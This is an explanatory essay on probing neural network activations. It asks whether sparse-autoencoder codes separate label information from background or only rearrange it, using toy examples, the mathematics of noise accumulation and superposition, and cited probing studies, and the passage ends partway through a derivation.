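# Sparse and dense hidden representations in probing: does sparsity separate information or only rearrange it?

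## Sparse codes, dense codes and what a probe measures

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation for that input, and each position in the list is a unit. People can rarely tell what a unit stands for by looking at it. Probing is a common way to find out what information the whole list contains. A researcher collects activations for many inputs with known labels, such as whether a review is positive or a verb is in the past tense. She then trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activation alone, without changing the network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed linear classifiers as a general tool for this and compared them to thermometers at many points in the model.

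Researchers can also recode an activation before they probe it, and in recent years a popular choice has been a sparse code, in which nearly all the numbers are zero. They disagree about whether recoding separates the information the probe needs from everything else in the activation, or only rearranges the same content and loses some of it.

### One activation in two forms

Take a toy layer with four units, and suppose its activation for some input is

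$$h = (1.5,\ 0.5,\ 1.5,\ 0.5).$$

All four numbers are non-zero. A representation in which most units are non-zero for a typical input is a *dense code*. But the same vector is also a sum of two directions:

$$h = 2\,(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5) + 1\,(0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5).$$

With a numbered list of directions in hand, one can record the activation by noting how much of each direction goes into it. If the list has eight entries and these two stand third and sixth, the record is

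$$z = (0,\ 0,\ 2,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0).$$

This is a *sparse code*, a representation in which only a small fraction of the units are non-zero for any one input. The list of directions is the *dictionary*. In the toy case, $z$ and the dictionary reconstruct $h$ exactly, but real sparse codes usually reconstruct the activation only approximately.

The *L0* of such a code is the average number of non-zero units per input (for this one input the count is 2). Its *expansion factor*, written $m/d$, is the number of units in the code divided by the number in the activation, here $8/4 = 2$. Real codes are much sparser than this toy example. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained codes of about 16,000 and 65,000 units for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, with target L0 values of 80 and 160, so roughly 0.1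 to 1 percent of the units are active at a time.

A sparse code need not be wider than the activation. Suppose the dictionary holds only four orthogonal directions, with the two above listed first and second. The code is then $(2, 1, 0, 0)$, which has four units, as $h$ does, and two of them are zero. Another way to get zeros is the *top-k* rule, which keeps the $k$ largest units and sets the rest to zero. Top-1 turns $(2, 1, 0, 0)$ into $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, which loses the information carried by the second direction.

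### Training and scoring a probe

Most probes are linear. For a yes/no label the usual choice is logistic regression, which gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted units and squashes the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit the probabilities to the training labels as closely as possible. As Alain and Bengio point out, this problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Researchers often add a penalty that keeps the weights small (L2) or drives many of them to zero (L1). They then score the probe on examples held out from training.

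Accuracy, the share of held-out examples the probe gets right, is the obvious score, and it misleads when the label is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test inputs have the label. A probe that outputs "no" every time is right 950 times. A probe that catches 40 of the 50 and raises 40 false alarms is also right 950 times. The F1 score separates them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use it as their main measure and compute it from true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

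$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The useful probe has precision 0.5 and recall 0.8, so its F1 is about 0.62, while the other probe's F1 is zero by convention. A third measure, AUC, is the chance that the probe assigns a higher probability to a random example with the label than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on the threshold between yes and no, which is why Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues chose it to compare probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025).

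A *k-sparse probe* is a linear probe with at most $k$ non-zero weights, so it uses at most $k$ units of the representation. There are too many subsets to try them all (about nine billion billion ways to choose 5 units from 16,000), so researchers rank the units one at a time and keep the best. Kantamneni and colleagues keep the units whose average value differs most between the two classes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks units by mutual information, which measures how much a unit's firing reveals about the label. Its method is a fair example of careful practice. The paper takes up to 2,000 training texts per class, removes duplicates (including test texts that also occur in training), and fits logistic regression on 1, 20 or 100 units. It sets the strength of the penalty by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training set into five parts and,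 for each part in turn, fits on the other four and checks on that one. The units are chosen again in every fold, because otherwise the labels of the held-out part would leak into the choice. The test set is used only after these steps.

The value of $k$ changes the score a good deal. For one sparse code of activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives averages over 113 tasks:

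| Units allowed | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.791 | 0.758 |
| 5 | 0.810 | 0.859 | 0.808 |

### Signal, background and the choice of probe

For a given label, the *signal* is the part of a representation that varies with the label, and the *background* is all its other variation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use a decomposition that makes this exact for linear purposes. They write the representation of an input $x$ as

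$$f(x) = W\tilde{z}(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $\tilde{z}$ is the quantity of interest after rescaling, $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder uncorrelated with $\tilde{z}$. The first term is the signal and $\varepsilon$ is the background. With a yes/no label, the signal comes down to the gap between the two class averages, and the background is the scatter around them.

A probe can succeed whether the signal makes up a large or a small part of the representation. In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues trained networks with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A linear readout recovered the target perfectly from both ($R^2$ of 1.000), although the target accounted for 99 percent of the representation's variance in one and 78 percent in the other.

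In the toy layer, let the label be whether the direction $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ is present, with the other direction as background. A linear probe on the dense activation $h$ can use the label's direction as its weights. The background then cancels, whatever its amount, and the weighted sum is exactly 1. A 1-sparse probe on $h$ fails because each unit's value could also occur in an input without the label, such as one with activation $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$ or $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. But on the code $(2, 1, 0, 0)$, a 1-sparse probe needs only the second unit.

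So the ranking of the two codes depends on the probe. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) proves that when one representation is an invertible linear transformation of another, an unpenalized linear predictor makes the same predictions from both. It also proves that when training pushes the predictor to use few units, the predictor generalizes better from a representation in which each unit tracks one underlying factor than from one that mixes the factors.

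### What decodability depends on

*Decodability* is how well a probe of a stated kind, trained on a stated amount of data, predicts the label on new inputs. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes this score as a function of the probe, the probe's training data, the network and the network's training data. People still tend to treat a high score as a fact about the network alone.

Decodability also differs from information in the technical sense. Each layer computes its activation from the one before, so a later layer cannot contain more information about the label than an earlier one. The label can still be far easier to decode from the later layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that a linear probe was wrong 99 percent of the time on the raw pixels and 31 percent of the time at the deepest block they probed. They compare a photograph of a lion with a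 printout of the image file's raw bytes, which contains at least as much information but would not let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Belinkov reports Pimentel and colleagues' view that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. But the aim is more often to measure how easily that information can be read from the representation, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) relays the concern that a large probe may learn the task by itself, so that its score reflects the probe more than the representation. Large probes also need more data.

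The amount of training data can reverse which of two representations scores higher. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each input is a string of $d$ bits and the label records whether the number of ones at certain fixed positions is odd. One representation is the raw string, and the other is the label with random errors in, say, 10 percent of cases. The noisy label gives 90 percent accuracy from the start and never improves. The raw string is useless at first, but once the training set contains $d$ linearly independent strings, a learner can solve for the positions and reach 100 percent, overtaking the noisy label.

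A language model produces a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must also choose what to give the probe, such as the last token's activation or an average over many. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers must match the model, the data, the selection of units and the classifier before they can explain why published comparisons of sparse and dense probes disagree.

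### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for making an activation sparse is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a sparse code. It has two halves. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the encoder computes the code $z$ with $m$ units from the activation $h$ with $d$ units, and the decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ from the code:

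$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which is where the zeros in the code come from. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second sums the magnitudes of the code's entries, and a larger $\lambda$ produces more zeros but a worse reconstruction. Because the penalty also shrinks the non-zero entries, Gao and colleagues drop it and apply the top-k rule in the encoder, which fixes the number of active units directly. He and colleagues instead learn a threshold for each unit and penalize the number of non-zero entries, so the number of active units can differ from token to token.

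None of these losses uses labels. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared error allocates the code's capacity according to distance in activation space, and a label someone later wants to predict may depend on large or small distances.

### Sparser and wider at once

An SAE normally makes the code both sparser and wider, often many times wider. The reason for the extra width is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as a projection from a larger concept space into a smaller activation space.

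Animal nervous systems do the same. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) describes how the fly's sense of smell passes a dense signal of 50 numbers to roughly 2,000 cells, a 40-fold expansion, with few cells responding to any one odor. *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding* (2021) notes that sensory systems often expand a signal in this way when they convert it from a dense to a sparse code, and studies the benefits of sparsity in particular.

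An SAE's code is both sparser and wider than the activation, so if a probe does better on the code, the cause may be the sparsity or the extra units. A linear probe has one weight per unit, so a wider code gives it more weights to fit, which can help or hurt its performance.

An SAE can also use fewer units than it has. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of an SAE's units stop firing during training when they took no steps to prevent it. A narrow dataset can reduce the number of active units further. A reader commenting on *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, a post from a 2023 research program, found that the same two units fired on all of the roughly 1,000 movie reviews in an SAE for an early layer of a small language model. A probe on that code therefore had two useful dimensions.

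In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) separately vary the expansion factor, from 1 to 256, and the share of active units, from 0.1 to 10 percent, and compare each sparse code with a dense one of the same width. People sometimes claim that sparsity alone should make a label easier to read "before dimensional expansion", with the number of units unchanged. The row with $m = d$ corresponds to this claim. In toy terms, $(2, 1, 0, 0)$ should be easier to read than $(1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5)$, and the eight-unit version should not be necessary.

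### Three things called sparse

The claim concerns sparse *activity*, measured by L0, where few units are non-zero for any one input. Sparse *connections* mean that few weights inside a network are non-zero, and a network with sparse connections can still produce dense activations. The fly has both kinds of sparsity. Each of the 2,000 cells receives input from only about 5 to 10 of the 50 channels, and few of the cells fire at once.

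A sparse *probe* limits how many units the probe may use, without changing the code. When Gurnee and colleagues report that "representational sparsity" increases on average with the size of a language model, they mean that a probe needs fewer neurons to detect a concept, not that fewer neurons are active. The notation adds to the confusion. In Gao and colleagues' "k-sparse autoencoder", $k$ is the number of active units in the code, while in a k-sparse probe it is the number of units the probe may use.

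These properties don't always occur together. A dense activation may have one unit that tracks a label, and a 1-sparse probe will then do well on it. A sparse code may spread one concept over many rarely active units, in which case a 1-sparse probe will miss most cases. Lamsiyah and colleagues list this spreading, called splitting, as a known behavior of SAEs.

### The two positions

Some researchers hold that an activation mixes the signal for any one label with a large background. In their view, a sparse code separates the two because few units are active besides those carrying the signal. They expect a probe on the sparse code to need fewer units or fewer examples, and to keep some of this advantage even when the number of units stays the same.

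Others argue that a sparse code can only rearrange or lose information in the activation, because the SAE computes the code from that activation. When a probe scores higher on the sparse code, they attribute the gain to the added units, a weak dense baseline or a kind of probe that suits sparse codes.

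## The case that sparsity separates signal from background

People often conflate two good arguments that a sparse code separates what a probe needs from everything else. The first is that a probe trained on few examples picks up chance patterns in the background, and a code that removes most of the background leaves fewer of these patterns to pick up. The second is that a layer that stores more concepts than it has units has to mix them, and sparse coding can sometimes separate them when a linear probe cannot. The arguments rest on different assumptions and imply gains in different situations.

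### What background units cost a probe

Suppose a representation has one unit whose average value differs by 1 between two classes, and 1,000 background units whose averages are the same in both. Every unit also varies independently from input to input, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone who knew which unit carried the signal could ignore the rest and put a cut-off halfway between its two averages, which are 2 standard deviations apart. She would be right 84 percent of the time.

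A probe has to learn this from examples. One simple probe weights each unit by the difference between its class averages in the training data. With 10 examples per class, the signal unit gets a weight near 1. The background units should get 0, but their class averages are noisy, and the difference between two of them has a variance of 2 × 0.5²/10 = 0.05. A typical background unit therefore gets a weight of about 0.22 in either direction. The squares of 1,000 such weights add up to about 50, compared with 1 for the signal unit. The gap between the classes in the probe's score is still 1, because only the signal unit contributes to it. But the noise in the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √51, or about 3.6, so the classes are only 0.28 standard deviations apart and the probe is right about 56 percent of the time.

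For a shift $\Delta$, noise $\sigma$, $B$ background units and $n$ examples per class, the same steps give

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\Delta/\sigma}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{2B\sigma^2}{n\Delta^2}}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{separation}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $t$. (The formula ignores small errors in the signal unit's own weight and in the cut-off.)

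| Examples per class | Background units | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.28 | 56% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.63 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.95 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.00 | 84% |

The formula depends on $B$ and $n$ only through the ratio $B/n$, so cutting the background from 1,000 units to 10 has the same effect as raising the number of examples per class from 10 to 1,000. With 10,000 examples per class, cutting the background gains almost nothing.

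Statisticians call this effect noise accumulation. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, studied it with gene-expression data in mind, where a researcher may have thousands of genes and a few dozen tissue samples. They prove an upper bound on the error rate that reduces to the formula above when the units are uncorrelated, the classes are of equal size and the units far outnumber the examples. They also show that the error rate can approach that of guessing even when the two classes are perfectly separable, because small errors in the class averages add up across units. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) explains that the signal stops growing once the useful units are included, but using all $p$ units carries a penalty of $\sqrt{p}$.

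### Silencing the background but not the signal

The second row of the table assumes that setting the other 990 units to zero leaves the signal intact. A simple threshold shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose the code sets every value within 1.29 of zero to zero. If the background units average zero, about 10 of the 1,000 stay active on any one input. These 10 change from input to input, but this doesn't hurt the separation, because a unit that is nearly always zero gets a smaller weight and adds less noise. With the signal intact, the separation is about 1.7.

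If the signal unit averages 1 when the label is present and 0 when it is absent, the threshold also silences it on about 72 percent of the inputs that have the label. A probe on the thresholded code then cannot exceed about 64 percent accuracy, however much training data it has. That is still better than the dense probe with 10 examples per class, but much worse than the dense probe with 10,000. If the signal unit averaged 3 instead of 1 when the label is present, it would exceed the threshold almost every time. A dense probe with 10 examples per class would then reach 88 percent, and a probe on the thresholded code would exceed 99 percent. So the argument works for rare, strong signals but can fail for weak ones.

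One objection is that a better probe could ignore the background by itself, without recoding the activation. Fan and Fan's remedy is to rank the units by how clearly their class averages differ and keep only the best. In the example, this usually works even with 10 examples per class, because the signal unit's difference is about 4.5 times the typical chance difference, while the largest of 1,000 chance differences is usually about 3.4 times the typical one. An L1 penalty can have a similar effect. Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* shows that with this penalty, the number of examples logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant units.

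But selection helps only when the shift in individual units stands out from chance. If the same shift is spread evenly over all 1,001 units, each moves by only about 0.03, far below the chance differences of 0.22, so the selective probe can't tell the shift from noise. The simple probe's separation is still 0.28, because with equal noise in every unit it depends only on the total length of the shift.

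A sparse code could help here. If its dictionary contains the direction of the shift, the code gathers the whole signal into one unit again, and a probe that selects or penalizes units can find it. Learning the dictionary requires only unlabeled activations, and a researcher can collect millions of those. The noise argument is strongest in this form, because researchers can use plentiful unlabeled data to find a direction that they could not find from a handful of labeled examples. This works only if the directions useful for reconstructing activations happen to include the one needed to predict the label.

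### More concepts than units

The overlap argument starts from superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the overlapping concept directions as almost at right angles to one another, and the activation is their weighted sum:

$$y = Wz.$$

Here $y$ is the activation, with $d$ units. The vector $z$ gives the amount of each of $m$ concepts in the input, and each column of $W$ is the layer's direction for one concept. Under superposition, $m$ is larger than $d$. An SAE's code is at best an estimate of the true $z$.

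A small case shows what goes wrong for a linear probe. Let a layer have two units and store three concepts, along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Suppose amounts are never negative and at most two concepts are active at once. An input with $z = (0.3,\ 1,\ 0)$ produces the activation $y = 0.3\,w_1 + w_2$, which is about $(-0.2,\ 0.87)$.

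All three concepts are *linearly represented*, since each adds its own direction in proportion to its amount. But concept 1 is not *linearly readable* from $y$. The inputs that contain it fill the whole plane except for the 120-degree wedge between $w_2$ and $w_3$, and a linear probe can't separate a wedge from the rest of the plane with one straight line. The natural probe, which answers "yes" when the first coordinate is positive, misses the input above. The activation still contains enough information to identify the concepts. Because $y$ lies between $w_1$ and $w_2$, those two concepts must be the active ones, and their amounts can be calculated. A probe on $z$ would need only the first unit to detect concept 1.

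The three directions cancel when added, so $z = (1.3,\ 2,\ 1)$ and infinitely many other values of $z$ produce exactly the same activation as $(0.3,\ 1,\ 0)$. Identifying the right one requires the sparsity assumption that at most two concepts are active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues stress that researchers routinely treat linear representation as if it guaranteed linear readability. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear decoder can recover a concept to within a small error, from non-linear superposition, where recovery requires a non-linear decoder.

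A unit that responds to several concepts is not enough to show superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such units also appear when a layer stores its concepts along perfectly orthogonal directions that do not line up with the units. A linear transformation can undo that mixing, so the mixing does not limit what a linear probe can recover.

### The price of reading linearly

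How many units does a layer need before a linear probe can read everything in it? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work this out for inputs with at most $k$ active concepts. A linear probe for concept $i$ has a vector of weights $b_i$, and its output is

$$b_i \cdot y = z_i\,(b_i \cdot w_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot w_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference, the amount by which other active concepts raise or lower the reading. Interference vanishes if the probe's weights are orthogonal to every other concept's direction, even when the concept directions are not orthogonal to each other. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap in a layer of two units. The probe for "cat" is at right angles to the direction for "happy", and both probes read perfectly. With more concepts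 than units, not every concept can have such a probe.

If at most $k$ concepts are active, and no amount exceeds 1, then keeping each overlap $b_i \cdot w_j$ below $\varepsilon/k$ keeps the total error below $\varepsilon$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ must grow as $k^2$. Garg and colleagues show that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ units are enough, and that nearly that many are necessary. With fewer than about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ units, some probe in any arrangement overlaps by more than $\varepsilon/k$ with at least $2k$ other concepts. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input with $k$ of those concepts fully active makes the reading wrong by more than $\varepsilon$.

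A non-linear method needs only on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ units. This comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. The usual guarantee rests on the *restricted isometry property*. A matrix $W$ has this property when it nearly preserves the length of every vector with few non-zero entries. Take two different lists with at most $k$ non-zero entries each. Their difference has at most $2k$, so if $W$ nearly preserves the length of such vectors, it cannot shrink the difference to nothing, and the two lists cannot produce the same activation. Random matrices of the right size have the property with high probability. (The three directions above don't have it, since $W$ sends $(1,\ 1,\ 1)$ to zero. There, the ban on negative amounts made up for it.)

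To recover $z$, one searches the lists that reproduce $y$ for the one whose entries have the smallest total magnitude. In practice, programs find an approximate match by iteration. They start from a guess, compare its reconstruction with the activation, adjust every entry, set small entries to zero and repeat. Iteration matters most when two directions overlap, because once one concept accounts for part of the activation, less evidence remains for the other. A single weighted sum per concept cannot take that into account.

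Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at a time, non-linear recovery needs about 920 units and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical hidden layer of a language model has 4,096 units, which is enough for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

These figures are rough because the theorems give the rate of growth but not the constant multiplier, which both figures assume is 1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations suggest a constant of about 2 on the non-linear side, which would raise 920 to about 1,840, still well within 4,096. Nobody seems to have measured the constant on the linear side. At these values, Garg and colleagues' lower bound for concepts that come in degrees is uninformative, because it applies only to errors above about 2.2, on a scale where amounts never exceed 1. Their bound for yes/no concepts does apply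 here.

A more serious qualification is that the squared cost buys a guarantee for every possible combination of active concepts, including the worst. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks what it takes to read one given combination correctly with high probability when the directions are random. Without added noise, the sufficient number of units is

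$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure. This grows in proportion to $k$, not $k^2$. For a million concepts, an allowed error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 percent, it comes to about 15,300 units with 100 concepts active and about 1,530 with 10. So with 10 active concepts, linear reading would be comfortable in a layer of 4,096 units. With 100 fully active it would fail. The formula is slightly conservative, but treating the interference as normally distributed still gives a requirement of about 13,000 units.

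Even that is a demanding standard for a probe, because it requires all million readings to be right at once, and most probes have to read only one label. In a layer of 4,096 units with random directions and 100 concepts fully active, the interference on any one reading has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or about 0.16. A cut-off at 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations away, so the probe errs on fewer than one input in a thousand. Across a million concepts, the same error rate produces about 700 false alarms per input, compared with 100 concepts actually present. With this kind of superposition, linear probes could not reliably list an activation's contents, but a single probe would lose little accuracy on a test set with equal classes. The interference would matter more for rare labels. If a concept occurs in one input out of 10,000, this probe raises about seven false alarms for every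 real case it catches.

These guarantees apply to methods that search for the best $z$ separately for each input. A standard SAE instead computes each unit in one pass, as a weighted sum followed by a threshold. Garg and colleagues prove that adding an offset and a rising activation function such as ReLU to a linear probe does not change how its requirements grow, and Vompa concludes that standard SAEs remain subject to the limits on linear reading. That holds for each unit alone, but a probe that adds several units together can do more. In the three-concept case, two ReLU units, one for each edge of the wedge, are enough to tell whether concept 1 is present. Garg and colleagues leave such two-layer decoders as an open problem.

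### From image patches to language models

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied the idea that a few active causes explain each input in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*. They learned a dictionary for small patches of natural photographs, requiring that a few entries added together roughly rebuild each patch. The learned entries looked like short edges at particular places and angles, which is also what simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Edges were not built into the method, and requiring sparsity on natural images was enough to produce them. Dictionary learning in this tradition alternates between finding the best sparse code for each input under the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to fit those codes.

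Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, follow the method from there into language, first to word vectors, then to BERT (an early transformer model from Google) and finally to SAEs on large language models. Much of the early evidence comes from a test called word intrusion, in which a person sees several words that score high on one unit, plus one that does not belong, and tries to spot the odd one out. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) found that people were right 57 percent of the time with the original dense word vectors and 71 percent with sparse ones. Murphy and colleagues (2012) had found a much larger difference, from 46 to 92 percent. But Murphy and colleagues' dense and sparse vectors predicted human behavior and brain scans about equally well. These results are some evidence for the case but also a reason for caution, because sparse codes made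 single units much easier for people to interpret without improving what the vectors as a whole could predict.

### What has to be true of the network

The overlap argument depends on activations being weighted sums of concept directions. Klindt and colleagues tested this on an image model. They added the activation for a picture of a dog to the activation for a picture of a cat, and compared the sum with the activation for a picture of both animals. The match was close, and over 10 such examples it was significantly better than a baseline, while adding the raw pixels gave no such result. They also cite a theorem that networks trained for classification recover the underlying concepts up to a linear transformation. The theorem applies only if the concepts can be recovered from the activation. With more concepts than units, that is possible only if the concepts are already sparse, so the theorem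 isn't independent support for sparsity.

Sparsity can single out one list of concepts only if few of them are active at a time. If too many are, as *Toy Models of Superposition* notes, several different lists can explain the same activation. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to check directly whether few are active. They learned a dictionary for each model's activations and estimated from the resulting codes how many directions were active, after confirming on artificial data that the estimate was accurate up to about 20. The token embeddings of BERT, GPT-2 and other small models were all sparser by this measure than random vectors from a normal distribution. So were the activations at every layer of four small BERT models, with the first and last layers the sparsest.

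This result is encouraging, but it comes from testing small models against a fairly weak alternative. Deng and colleagues also found that when the true number of concepts is much larger than the number of units, their method begins to confuse sparse data with normally distributed noise. The test is therefore least reliable when superposition is heaviest, which is the case that matters most for the overlap argument.

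The dictionary must also be right, which seems to be the hardest of the conditions discussed here to meet. Every guarantee from compressed sensing assumes that $W$ is known, but nobody knows $W$ for a language model. A method that learns the wrong directions can reconstruct activations quite well and still spread the signal for one label across a dozen units. Simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, in which the true directions were known, suggest that learning the wrong directions is the main reason SAEs fall short of what the theory allows.

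### What the case predicts

If the noise argument is right, a sparse code should help most when labeled examples are few, and the gain should fade as more are added. Probes that select or penalize units should benefit more than probes that use all units without restriction. The gain should appear even when the code is no wider than the activation, provided the dictionary aligns with the label. A random expansion has no learned dictionary, so any gain from it would need another explanation.

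If the overlap argument is right, more training data should not remove the gain from sparsity, because the problem is the shape of the boundary between the classes, not noise in the probe's weights. The gain should appear for rare labels, for inputs with many active concepts, and for combinations of concepts that the probe never saw in training. Given a good dictionary, a method that searches for the best code for each input should beat a one-pass encoder. Because undoing superposition requires room for every concept, the gain should appear mostly in codes that are wider than the original activation.

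## The case that sparsity only rearranges or discards information

Neither the noise argument nor the overlap argument claims that a sparse code adds information about the label, and it couldn't. Anyone who has the activation can run the SAE's encoder on it, so every prediction that is possible from the code is also possible from the activation. The formal version of this point is the *data-processing inequality*. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it for any function $t$ of the data, which here is the encoder:

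$$I(t(h);\,Y) \le I(h;\,Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $Y$ is the label. The two sides are equal when the activation can be computed from the code, as in the toy layer. The inequality holds even though the SAE's training used millions of other activations to choose $t$, because after training $t$ is a fixed function whose only input is the activation.

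So if a probe scores higher on the code, the reason must lie in how that kind of probe uses the new arrangement.

### Rearrangements that make no difference

Some rearrangements cannot help a linear probe at all. In the toy layer, the matrix

$$M = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns the dense activation $(1.5,\ 0.5,\ 1.5,\ 0.5)$ into the sparse code $(2,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0)$. $M$ is a rotation, so it preserves all lengths and angles. If a probe on $h$ has weights $w$, a probe on the code with weights $Mw$ gives the same score to every input, because $(Mw)\cdot(Mh) = w \cdot h$. The same trick works for any invertible matrix $A$, with weights $(A^{-1})^\top w$, which is why an unpenalized linear probe makes the same predictions from both representations.

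This assumes that a single set of weights fits best. With fewer examples than units, many sets of weights may fit the training labels perfectly, and the choice among them can depend on the representation. That is one reason to add a penalty on the weights, but a penalty makes the scale of the units matter. If $A$ multiplies one unit by 10, a tenth of the original weight on that unit has the same effect on the probe's output, and the L2 penalty on that weight is a hundredth as large.

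Rotations don't change the scale, and a probe with an L2 penalty is indifferent to them. The cleanest case is ridge regression, which fits a numerical label by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights. Stack the activations of $n$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, and their labels in a vector $y$. The fitted predictions are $Ky$, where

$$K = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

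Now rotate every activation, which replaces $X$ with $XQ$ for some matrix with $QQ^\top = I$. The bracket becomes $Q^\top(X^\top X + n\lambda I)\,Q$, its inverse is $Q^\top(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}Q$, and the outer factors cancel:

$$XQ\;Q^\top(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}Q\;Q^\top X^\top = K.$$

So the ridge probe makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, whatever the labels and however few examples there are. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves the stronger result that two representations have the same $K$ exactly when they have the same $XX^\top$, the table of inner products between inputs. Adding units that are always zero doesn't change this table. Copying every unit doubles it, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Zeros and extra units therefore affect a ridge probe's predictions only when they come with a change in how similar the inputs are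 to one another.

Logistic regression with an L2 penalty behaves the same way. Ng proves this using the fact that rotating the inputs and the weights together changes neither the scores nor the length of the weight vector.

These results rule out the simplest form of the claim, that a code is easier to read just because most of its numbers are zero. They do not cover real SAEs, whose encoders apply a threshold, a nonlinear operation that changes the inner products. Any gain a ridge probe gets from an SAE's code comes from that change.

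### What a limited probe can gain

The data-processing inequality concerns a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original text, since enough computation would decrypt it. Without the key, though, a realistic reader can do almost nothing with it. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use:

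$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

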